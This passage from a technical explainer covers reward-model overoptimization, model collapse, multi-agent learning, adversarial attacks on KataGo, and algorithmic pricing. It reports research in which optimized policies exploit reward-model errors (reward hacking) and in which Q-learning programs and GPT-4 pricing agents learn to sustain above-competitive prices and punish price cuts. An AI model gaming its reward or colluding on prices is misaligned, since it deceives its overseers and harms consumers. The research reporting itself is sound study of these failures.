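As a policy is optimized further against a reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues chose a formula for the true reward under best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best formula was d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. This formula also rises and then falls.

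Random errors in the reward model do not explain the fall in true quality. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a response with a score of 4 would have an expected true quality of 2, and a higher score would always mean a higher expected quality. The errors must therefore follow some other pattern, such as growing as responses become less like the training data. For example, if the training data contains answers of 50 to 200 words and people prefer the longer ones, the reward model may extrapolate and keep rewarding length far beyond what anyone wants.

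Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A penalty for moving away from the original model did no more than stopping training early would, although this may depend on the training settings. Because the "true" reward came from another model, the experiment does not show when real people would become less satisfied.

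Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their results when GPT-4's judgments replace the true reward. Correcting for response length did not solve the overoptimization problem. It remains unclear how quickly more data helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear formula for its effect.

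### Models trained on their own output

Generative models also produce data that later models may train on, for example when developers collect text from the web. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorate when each generation trains on the output of the previous one, and that rare kinds of content disappear first. They called this *model collapse*.

Errors can accumulate when each model learns only from the previous model's output. In a simple example, a model estimates the average of numbers with a variance of 1 from 100 real examples, so its typical error is 0.1. It then generates 100 new numbers around its estimate, also with a variance of 1, and the next model learns only from those. Each generation adds a new random error to the errors it inherits, and nothing corrects the estimate, so the variance of the error is 0.01 × t after t generations.

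If developers instead keep the real examples and all earlier synthetic ones, each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The second generation's new error has a weight of 1/2, the third's has a weight of 1/3, and so on. The variance is then 0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which stays below 0.0165.

| Generation | Typical error, old data replaced | Typical error, old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
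| 10 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast and concludes that models do not collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. In the example, keeping the old data limits the error to about 28% above the first model's, but no later model improves on the first. The hundredth generation also has to train on 100 times as much data as the first.

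Keeping the real data also matters for rare cases. A batch of synthetic examples may by chance contain none of a rare kind, and a successor model trained only on that batch could not learn that the kind exists.

Researchers use "model collapse" for several problems, which explains some of the disagreement about how serious it is. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* studies errors that grow without limit, and distinguishes them from output that shrinks to a few types, output that becomes uniform, and flaws in one model's output that its successors amplify. Its experiments drew synthetic data from each model at random. It leaves for future work the case where people filter the synthetic data first, as when they rate a chatbot's responses.

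## Several agents learning at once

A recommender can change its users' interests, but in the simulations described so far the rule for how users react stayed the same. When two learners share an environment, the way each one reacts changes as it learns. This can happen with warehouse robots, traffic lights at neighbouring junctions and competing sellers' pricing programs. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty as a moving target. Each agent tries to learn the best response to the others' behaviour, but that behaviour keeps changing because the others are learning too.

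### Markov games

The usual model of this situation is a *Markov game*. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each of N agents, a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions. At every step, each agent i picks an action from its policy π_i. With one agent, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

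Suppose there are two agents, and agent 1 pays attention only to the state and its own action. The transition rule it experiences is an average of the true rule over the other agent's choices:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over a₂

P₁ changes whenever agent 2 learns, even though T never changes. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) write the same average for any number of agents and note that only the other agents' policies change in it.

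For example, two robots keep meeting at a doorway. If robot 1 goes while robot 2 waits, robot 1 always gets through. If both go, robot 1 gets through 20% of the time. When robot 2 waits at 90% of meetings, robot 1's chance of getting through if it goes is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If robot 2 learns to wait at only 30% of meetings, that chance falls to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The same action in the same place now works about half as often, although the doorway hasn't changed.

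As with the hospital's specialist team, the link appears only if the model leaves out a variable, in this case robot 2's action. The model then needs a mechanism edge from robot 2's policy to the outcome. That policy depends on how robot 1 behaves, so robot 1's own learning eventually changes how the doorway seems to work.

### Chasing each other in matching pennies

Two learners can fail to settle even in a simple game. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x be player 1's probability of heads minus their probability of tails, so x is 1 for always heads, 0 for an even mix and −1 for always tails, and define y in the same way for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is xy and player 2's is −xy. The only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone, is x = y = 0.

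Suppose that at each step both players move 0.1 times the slope of their own payoff:

x_new = x + 0.1y

y_new = y − 0.1x

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes (x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)². The cross terms cancel, leaving 1.01(x² + y²). The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step and doubles in about 140 steps.

| Step | Player 1's chance of heads | Player 2's chance of heads | Distance from equilibrium |
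|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 50.0% | 0.100 |
| 16 | 49.9% | 44.6% | 0.108 |
| 32 | 44.1% | 50.3% | 0.117 |
| 47 | 49.8% | 56.3% | 0.126 |
| 63 | 56.8% | 50.0% | 0.137 |

Player 2 responds to player 1's extra heads by showing more tails, and player 1 then moves towards tails. After 63 steps they have gone once round the equilibrium and ended up further from it, although each step improves the player's payoff against the other's current behaviour. Steps of 0.01 slow the outward movement by a factor of 100 but don't reverse it. If the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, they circle the equilibrium without settling or spiralling outwards.

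If both players instead receive xy, the updates become x_new = x + 0.1y and y_new = y + 0.1x, and from the same starting point both players reach "always heads" in about 32 steps. If player 1 had started at 45% heads, both would have settled on tails. Whether simultaneous learning is stable therefore depends on how the agents' interests relate, as well as on how they learn.

### Ignoring the other learners

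Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the existing methods into five groups, from least to most sophisticated: ignoring the other agents' changes, forgetting old data, responding to a set of expected opponents, learning a model of the opponents, and reasoning about what the opponents think. Independent learners belong to the first group, since each one runs an ordinary learning algorithm and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

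This removes the theoretical guarantee that the algorithm will converge, but the algorithm often works anyway. Foerster and colleagues cite substantial evidence of success with independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the long-run value of its own actions. They explain that an agent can learn well if it can track the others' gradual changes.

In the doorway example, suppose robot 1 goes every time, while the share of meetings at which robot 2 waits falls steadily from 90% to 30% over 600 meetings. If robot 1 averages all 600 outcomes, it estimates its chance of getting through as 68%, although the chance is now 44%. If it averages only the last 100, it estimates 48%. Forgetting old data removes most of the error but makes the estimate noisier, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points instead of 2.

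The evidence that Foerster and colleagues cite does not involve deep neural networks. A case from computer networking is less encouraging. In *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022) simulated routers that each learned where to forward requests for data. In a network with one user and one data source, the learning routers delivered 10% to 36% less data per second than routers that always used the link with the shortest delay unless it failed.

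To test the effect of a second learner, Tayeen and colleagues then trained one router alone, with every other router already forwarding correctly, and trained it again at the same time as a router further along the path. The first router's reward was lower and fluctuated more when the second was also learning. This is good evidence that simultaneous learning hurt performance, but simultaneous learning probably explains only part of the 10% to 36% gap, because the routers also received delayed rewards and could not see whether two of their links led to the same congested path.

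### Correcting old experience

DQN stabilizes training by learning from a store of past experiences, called a *replay memory*. When several agents learn at once, this memory contains experiences with partners whose behavior has since changed.

Foerster and colleagues tested two corrections. The first applies the reweighting idea to the other agents' actions. The learner stores the probability of its partners' actions at the time, and later weights each experience by the new probability of those actions divided by the old one. When robot 2 goes from waiting at 90% of meetings to waiting at 30%, robot 1 gives old meetings where robot 2 waited a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and those where it went a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7. The corrected estimate of robot 1's chance of getting through is 0.9 × 1/3 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is correct.

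This correction works because the true transition rule stayed fixed and robot 1 knew robot 2's policy at both times. It is only approximate when agents see different parts of the state, and it becomes imprecise as the agents settle on nearly fixed choices. If robot 2 had gone through the door at only 1% of the old meetings, each of those would get a weight of 70, and the estimate would depend on a few cases.

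The second correction, which Foerster and colleagues call a fingerprint, adds two numbers to each agent's input: how far training had progressed when the experience occurred, and how often agents were then acting at random. These numbers roughly track how the partners were behaving, so the network can learn separate values for early and late partners without access to their policies.

They tested both methods on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each of three or five soldiers. Uncorrected replay did better than no replay. With networks that received only the current observation, the fingerprint improved results greatly and the weights improved them slightly. With networks that had memory, the gains were smaller, and in the three-soldier battles neither correction helped. These networks could already distinguish early experiences from late ones, for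 instance because teammates moved at random early in training.

### A critic that sees everyone's actions

The doorway's behaviour is stable once both robots' actions are known. Robot 1 gets through with probability 1 if only it goes and 0.2 if both go, whatever their policies. In symbols, with the policies of all N agents written out:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N)

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) builds on this fact. Each agent has an actor, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which predicts rewards to train the actor. During training, each critic receives the actions of all the agents and may also receive their observations. Each actor receives only the information its own agent will have in use, and developers discard the critics after training. This arrangement is called a *centralised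 critic*.

In one test, a speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target but can't move, while a listener can move but doesn't know the target. With centralised critics, the listener reached the target 84% of the time. With five standard methods that trained the agents separately, it did so between 14% and 32% of the time. With these methods, the listener typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the agents lacked a consistent signal to learn from, because the speaker lost reward for a correct message whenever the listener went the wrong way.

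Noise of this kind grows quickly with the number of agents. If ten agents each choose between two actions at random and receive a reward only when all ten pick the first, one attempt in 1,024 earns a reward on average.

With a centralised critic, part of the learning problem is still non-stationary. The next state depends only on the current state and all the agents' actions, but the long-run value of an action also depends on what the other agents will do later. Lowe and colleagues therefore update each critic using recent copies of the other agents' policies. Each actor's best policy can also change when the others' policies do, as in matching pennies. Training requires every agent's observations and actions, which a simulator can supply but competing companies usually would not. The critic's input also grows with each added agent.

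*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that newer methods often perform better than the original algorithm, but that centralised critics have become widespread.

### Modelling the others and anticipating their learning

An agent that cannot see the other agents' policies can try to infer them from behaviour. Lowe and colleagues tested this in the speaker and listener task by having each agent learn a model of its partner. The speaker's model of the listener was quite inaccurate, yet the pair succeeded as often as it did with the true policies. So an agent may need only a rough model of its partner.

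Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give two reasons why modelling other agents is hard in general. First, the agents' policies keep changing, so the data do not come from a single policy. Second, if the agents all model one another, agent 1 has to predict what agent 2 expects agent 1 to do, and so on without end.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces LOLA, a method in which a learner predicts how its opponent will learn. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to improve its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), given the opponent's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA learner instead improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's expected next learning step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can account for how its own behaviour will change the opponent's.

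In matching pennies, player 1 expects player 2 to move y by −ηx, where η is the size of player 2's step. LOLA adds a term for the effect of this move on player 1's payoff, so player 1's step changes from 0.1y to 0.1(y − ηx). If y is positive, showing more heads raises player 1's current payoff but also pushes player 2 towards tails, and the extra term accounts for this. Player 2 makes the corresponding correction. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(0.99² + 0.1²), or about 0.995, so the players get about 0.5% closer at each step instead of 0.5% further away.

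Foerster and colleagues ran 50 trials of a repeated version in which players could respond to the previous round. When both players used LOLA, they ended up playing the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, while ordinary learners never did.

They also tested the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3.

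| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA learners usually arrived at tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. An ordinary learner always gained by switching to LOLA, whichever method its opponent used. A more elaborate version that modelled its opponent as a LOLA learner gained nothing further.

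In these results, each agent knows its opponent's parameters and payoffs exactly. In a harder game, two agents collect coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the rate fell to about 60%. Ordinary learners collected both colours indiscriminately.

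*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA also assumes the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. Each player then expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return, and as a result the players can move away from stable solutions they have already reached. *LOQA* (2024) describes several repairs, including COLA, which makes the learners' assumptions about each other consistent, and SOS, which mixes LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

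### Partners from another training run

Agents can learn to work together and still fail with partners they didn't train with. Suppose we train ten pairs separately on the version of matching pennies where both players receive xy, and five pairs learn to show heads while the other five learn to show tails. Every pair earns the full payoff of 1, but a player matched with a random partner from another run agrees with that partner only four times in nine and earns about −0.11 on average.

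Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) turned this comparison into a test called *joint-policy correlation* in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They train the same agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then pair the first agent from each run with the second agent from every run. If D is the average reward of agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D.

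The test was applied to games in which agents move around a grid and see only part of it. In laser tag, an agent scores by tagging the other with a light beam. In the gathering game, agents collect apples. In the pathfinding game, both agents score once both reach their destinations.

| Game | Independent learners, same run | Independent learners, other runs | Loss | Population training, same run | Population training, other runs | Loss |
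|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 62% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 8% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 139.7 | 138.7 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | 90.2 | 91.5 | None |

The independent learners did much worse in laser tag when paired with players they hadn't trained with, but hardly any worse in the other two games. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the other two games need no coordination. The rewards in the table are the sum of both players' scores, so the drop in laser tag means that players who hadn't trained together tagged each other less often. It doesn't show which of them was playing worse.

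Testing agents only with their training partners would not have revealed the problem, because each agent was fitted to an environment that included those partners' policies, much as a regression line depends on its training inputs.

Population training, the remedy in the right half of the table, starts with one random policy per player. In each round, every player trains a new policy against a mixture of the other players' accumulated policies and adds it to its own collection. The researchers then play the policies against one another and use the average rewards to choose the next mixture. Independent learning is the special case in which each player always trains against the other players' latest policies.

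For the grid games, Lanctot and colleagues used a version that needs less computation and trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. On the largest laser-tag map, three levels reduced the loss from 72% to 25%, five to 16% and ten to 15%, so most of the gain came from the first three levels. The full version needs much more computation as players are added because its table has an entry for every combination of policies. Ten policies each for five players would require 100,000 entries.

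Robustness to strangers came with lower rewards in the pathfinding game, where agents from population training earned 91.5 with strangers and independent learners earned 106.3. In a simplified form of poker, the population methods won more against fixed, weaker opponents, but a rival method eventually came closer to an equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit a player. Winning more against fixed opponents therefore did not mean being harder to exploit.

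Lowe and colleagues tried a similar idea on a smaller scale, giving each agent two or three policies and picking one at random for each episode. Agents trained this way beat agents with a single policy.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

*Self-play*, in which a program trains against copies of itself, produced the strongest Go programs. Storing older versions and sometimes playing against them widens the range of opponents. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) reports that this had produced policies that generalise well in Go.

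Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found an exception in 2023. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against superhuman versions of KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering it into unusual positions that the program badly misjudged. A strong amateur learned the main strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help during the game.

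Freezing KataGo made the attack easier to learn. Because KataGo didn't change, the adversary faced a constant transition rule, and so an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, while KataGo could not learn from its losses. Years of strong results against people and other programs had not exposed the weakness, because those opponents rarely produced the positions the attack relied on.

A later study by some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. The defences gave some protection against the original attack, but newly trained adversaries could still beat every defended program. This is strong evidence that patching known weaknesses was not enough in Go, where the rules are fixed and the program can generate unlimited training games. The study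 doesn't show how easily an attacker could defeat a system that it can't play against thousands of times.

### Pricing programs

Learning agents can also settle into behaviour that benefits them and harms others. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. If the rival never reacts, the cut earns the station 4 more every day. If the rival responds with five days of low prices, the station gains 4 on the first day and loses 4 on each of the next five, so it does better by keeping its price high. A forecast that treats the rival's price as fixed would wrongly predict that the cut raises the station's total earnings.

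Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated with a temporary price war, after which both gradually returned to high prices. The retaliation shows that the programs had learned to sustain high prices rather than failed to discover lower ones.

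The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a simple simulated market, so a real company would be unlikely to run it on live customers. Language models avoid this problem because they start with general knowledge. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in similar simulations, and the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The models' weights stayed fixed between rounds, but each model read the past prices, so a model can adapt to a rival without retraining.

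German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with local competitors, but did not rise at adopting stations without any. In areas with two or three stations, margins increased only when all of them had adopted.

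One would expect that pattern if the programs learned to soften competition, since software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. However, the researchers inferred adoption from prices and could not see the algorithms, so they could not check whether the programs punished price cuts as Calvano's did.

### Agents that read each other's code

Most agents have to guess one another's policies, but if the policies are computer programs, each can read the other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this can make cooperation stable even when the players meet only once. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets −1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who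 switched gets −2 at best, so neither gains by switching.

A program that compares text is fragile, because one extra space would make it defect. Reading another agent's neural network is also hard, because its behaviour is spread over millions of parameters. Lin and colleagues propose having a language model read the other agent's code, write a program in response, test it in the game and revise it using the score and any errors. The agents take turns, each responding to the other's current code.

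Lin and colleagues report that this approach solved several simple coordination games and a small cooperative grid world. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) with first demonstrating that language models can play games by reading each other's source code. Coordination games are a favourable test for taking turns to update programs, because the best response to a partner who shows heads is to show heads as well. In matching pennies, each new program would exploit the last one, and the players could keep changing for ever. Competing companies also have little reason to show each other their pricing code.

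### Noticing a change during training

If an agent could tell when its partners had changed, it could discard old data at the right moment. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested whether rewards alone can reveal such changes. They trained agents on a version of the speaker and listener task, using the centralised-critic method of Lowe and colleagues. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, they changed either the landmarks' colours or which landmark earned the reward.

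Their detector averages the rewards of the last eight episodes, measures how quickly that average changes, and raises an alarm if recent values look different from earlier ones. They compared it with two simpler detectors that used the same statistical test.

| Detector | Change | Average delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Reward | 251 | 11 |
| Full method | Colours | 262 | 8 |
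| Averaged rewards only | Reward | 104 | 298 |
| Averaged rewards only | Colours | 52 | 300 |
| Raw rewards | Reward | 18,424, in one run of three | 0 |
| Raw rewards | Colours | 4,178, in one run of three | 0.3 |

Eleven false alarms in 20,000 episodes is about one every 1,800 episodes. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would take about 1,800 episodes on average to raise one after the change, so a delay of 251 suggests that the method responded to the change. But there were only three runs of each kind, and the delay varied widely between them. An agent that discarded its data at every alarm would also have done so needlessly about ten times before the change.

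These changes were abrupt, whereas partners who are learning usually change gradually. The detector squares the change in the eight-episode average reward from one episode to the next, which makes gradual changes hard to detect. If the reward suddenly falls by 8 points, the average drops by 1 point per episode, and the squared change is 1. If the same fall takes 80 episodes, the average drops by about 0.1 points per episode, and the squared change is 0.01. A partner's slow learning could therefore reduce an agent's reward as much as a sudden change in the task without triggering the detector.

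## Testing whether mechanisms are linked

Detecting a change in an agent's rewards shows that something is different, but not whether one mechanism changed because another did. Testing that requires an experiment, data from several environments, or control over the predictions people receive.

### Changing one mechanism and waiting

The most direct test is to change one mechanism and see whether another changes too. The discovery algorithm of Kenton and colleagues does this for every pair. To test whether an edge runs from one mechanism to another, it fixes all the others, sets the first to different values and compares the second across those values. As with the mouse, the change has to apply in every episode. After learning has settled, the experimenter measures the second mechanism from many outcomes.

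Holding the other mechanisms fixed separates direct links from indirect ones. In the actor-critic learner, changing how actions lead to states alters the critic's predictions, which in turn alter the actor's choices. If the experimenter holds the critic fixed, the actor doesn't change, so the graph has an edge from the transition mechanism to the critic but none to the actor.

This precision can require many experiments. If a system has three mechanisms with ten possible settings each, the algorithm may need 100 experiments for each mechanism, or 300 in total. With six mechanisms the total is 600,000, and each experiment has to run until learning settles. The algorithm can stop early when it finds an edge, but it has to try every combination to rule one out. Kenton and colleagues note that faster algorithms exist but usually need stronger assumptions. Someone who only wants to know whether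 reweighting will fail can change P(X), let everything else adapt, and check P(Y|X). That takes far fewer experiments but doesn't identify the path.

The experimenter has to know how long adaptation takes. Suppose a hospital admits more patients over seventy, and its staff gradually learn to treat them better, eventually cutting their risk of a complication from 20% to 10%. If the staff close a tenth of the remaining gap each month, the risk is 19% after one month and 12.8% after a year. With 500 older patients, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a test after one month would probably miss the link. Waiting a year would reveal it, but other things also change in a year, so the experimenter needs to compare the hospital with others whose intake stayed the same. Some systems never settle. For example, two ordinary learners playing matching pennies keep cycling through strategies,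 so the result depends on when the experimenter measures it.

Joint-policy correlation, the test that pairs agents from different training runs, skips the waiting, because nobody adapts to the new partner.

Economists cannot reset a national economy, so they test for super-exogeneity using policy changes that happened for other reasons. The same approach works with any set of environments that differ.

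### Counting changes that occur together

Suppose an analyst compares the current records of 100 hospitals with those from five years earlier. The mix of patients, P(X), has changed at 40 of them, and the risk for a given kind of patient, P(Y|X), has changed at 30. If the changes were unrelated, about 12 hospitals would have both, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so 20 hospitals with both would be unlikely to occur by chance.

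The count doesn't show that the new patients caused the new treatment. Perhaps 15 of the hospitals joined a network that sent them older patients and also imposed a new treatment. Among the other 85, 25 have a new mix of patients and 15 have a new treatment, and about 4 have both by chance. The total is again about 19 or 20, although the mix of patients didn't influence the treatment at any hospital. An analyst who knew which hospitals had joined could check the others separately and find no more with both changes than expected by chance. Otherwise, the two explanations fit the records equally well.

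Poor measurement can produce the same pattern. For example, if an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the line's slope may change whenever P(X) does, even if the relationship stays the same. Large hospitals also have enough records to reveal small changes in both P(X) and the mechanism, so statistically significant changes coincide more often than the changes themselves. It is therefore better to measure the size of each shift than to count the significant ones.

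*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) used data from two projects that repeated the same psychology experiments at many sites. The data covered 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, and recorded participants' age, gender, education, income and political views. The paper predicted the result at one site from the data at another. Predictions that adjusted only for the mix of participants missed the actual result too often, so P(Y|X) also differed between sites.

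The size of the shift in P(X) often bounded the size of the shift in P(Y|X), but this pattern appeared only after Jin and colleagues standardised both shifts. Prediction intervals based on this bound were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals.

The pattern means that the participants at a new site carry some information about how far the outcome rule has moved, so independence fails in the information sense, but this isn't evidence of influence. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each site departs from the original study in many small, random ways that affect everything at once. They limit the finding to studies like these, where researchers try to keep conditions the same. It might not apply if one study recruited students and the next recruited only middle-aged people.

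### Methods that assume independent changes

Much of the work on changing environments assumes mechanism independence, so it cannot test it. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, use changes between environments to identify which variable is the cause. If X causes Y and only one of P(X) and P(Y|X) changes, then P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change, so the causal direction is the one with fewer changes. If both mechanisms change, all four distributions usually change, and the comparison cannot identify the direction.

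Suppose two mechanisms each have a 20% chance of changing between two environments. If they change independently, exactly one changes in 32% of comparisons, and ten separate comparisons have a 98% chance of including at least one such case. If they always change together, no comparison will show one changing without the other.

Linked mechanisms can also make the method give the wrong answer. When the inputs to the efficient sensor shifted from p(x) = 2x to a uniform distribution, the sensor's curve adapted from x² to x, and its outputs stayed uniform. P(X) and P(Y|X) both changed, but in the reverse factorization, P(Y)P(X|Y), only P(X|Y) changed, so counting changes would lead to the conclusion that the output is the cause.

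Perry and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the mechanisms change independently, that at least one but not all of them change, that the causal graph is the same in every environment, and that effects don't cancel. They also assume that any hidden common cause is constant within each environment. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) uses a similar principle, and its method still works with particular types of hidden common cause.

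Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, assume independent mechanisms in order to detect hidden common causes of a treatment and its outcome, which nobody can rule out from a single data set. Under that assumption, there must be a hidden common cause if one patient's treatment carries information about the outcome of another patient at the same hospital, after the analyst accounts for the second patient's own treatment and both patients' recorded characteristics.

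Suppose half of all hospitals give a drug to 80% of patients, and 70% of those treated recover. The other half give it to 20%, and only 50% of those treated recover because the staff have less practice. Each hospital chooses whom to treat at random, so nothing hidden affects both treatment and recovery. But if a treated patient is in a hospital where another patient there also got the drug, the hospital probably uses it often, and the treated patient's chance of recovery is 69%. If the other patient did not get it, the chance is 60%. The test would indicate a hidden common cause, but the difference comes from a link between two mechanisms, how often the hospital uses the drug and how well it works there.

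Karlsson and Krijthe note that dependent mechanisms violate the assumptions of their test for hidden common causes. An analyst who knows that every hospital chose at random which patients to treat can rule out hidden common causes of treatment and recovery. The dependence that would normally indicate such causes is then evidence of linked mechanisms.

### Separating a model's effect from outside change

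When data change after a model is deployed, Fybish and Susnjak call the shift endogenous if the model caused it and exogenous if it would have happened anyway, as with population ageing. Suppose a hospital introduces a model and staff use it for a random half of patients. If the readmission rate falls from 40% to 25% in that half and from 40% to 35% in the other, outside changes account for 5 points of the larger fall and the model accounts for the other 10.

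This comparison doesn't work if the model changes which people turn up, because both halves come from the same pool. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) handle this problem by dividing a feature into bands and giving every case in a band the same prediction, whatever the truth. They swap the predictions repeatedly, each time after a fixed number of cases. Changes that the predictions cause should reverse with each swap, and other changes usually won't.

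Suppose a lender approves only lower-income applicants for 1,000 applications and then only higher-income applicants for the next 1,000. In each block, approvals attract similar people and raise the approved group's share of applicants by 4 points. A recession also raises the lower-income share by 2 points per block. The lower-income share therefore rises by 6 points in the first block and falls by 2 in the second. Half the difference between these changes is the effect of the lender's decisions, 4 points, and their average is the effect of the recession, 2 points.

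The published detector compares the first 100 and last 100 cases of each block and records how the shares of correct and incorrect predictions change. After 100,000 cases, a statistical test checks whether the two sets of changes differ. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data, where each prediction could make similar cases slightly more or less common. The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm in two of their experiments.

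| Strength of the model's influence | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Predictions make similar cases more common, in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The detector can't distinguish the weakest influence from none. Across all the experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. The significance threshold of 0.01 should give false alarms in about 1% of tests, though Gower-Winter and colleagues consider the observed rate low. If one deployed model in ten influenced its data, and a detector caught 94% of those and raised false alarms for 10% of the rest, about half of its alarms would be false.

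Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they happened more often than the swaps. Gradual changes also did little harm in the experiments, but Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that a group of cases drifting from one band to another within a block would mislead the detector. Longer blocks make weak influence easier to find but leave more time for such drift.

They also tried two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the features, detected all but the weakest influence when it ran alongside a simple classifier, and did better than the new method. But it can't distinguish changes caused by the model from changes caused by something else. DDM, which monitors a model's errors, detected nothing, because the feedback didn't increase the errors.

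The new method worked less well when another model made some of the predictions, especially if that model also influenced the data. Once such a model becomes performatively stable, the data stop changing and the model can look as if it had no influence, so the test has to be run before then.

Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback, so they added artificial feedback to three public data sets. The detector found nearly all of it in data on water quality and loans, except at the weakest setting. It found none in data on credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases are fraudulent. A window of 100 cases would contain a fraudulent one only about one time in six.

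The main practical obstacle is that the method must make wrong predictions on purpose. Over two blocks, each band gets each prediction once, so about half of the predictions are wrong. That might be acceptable for video recommendations but not for diagnoses.

### The prediction as a cause

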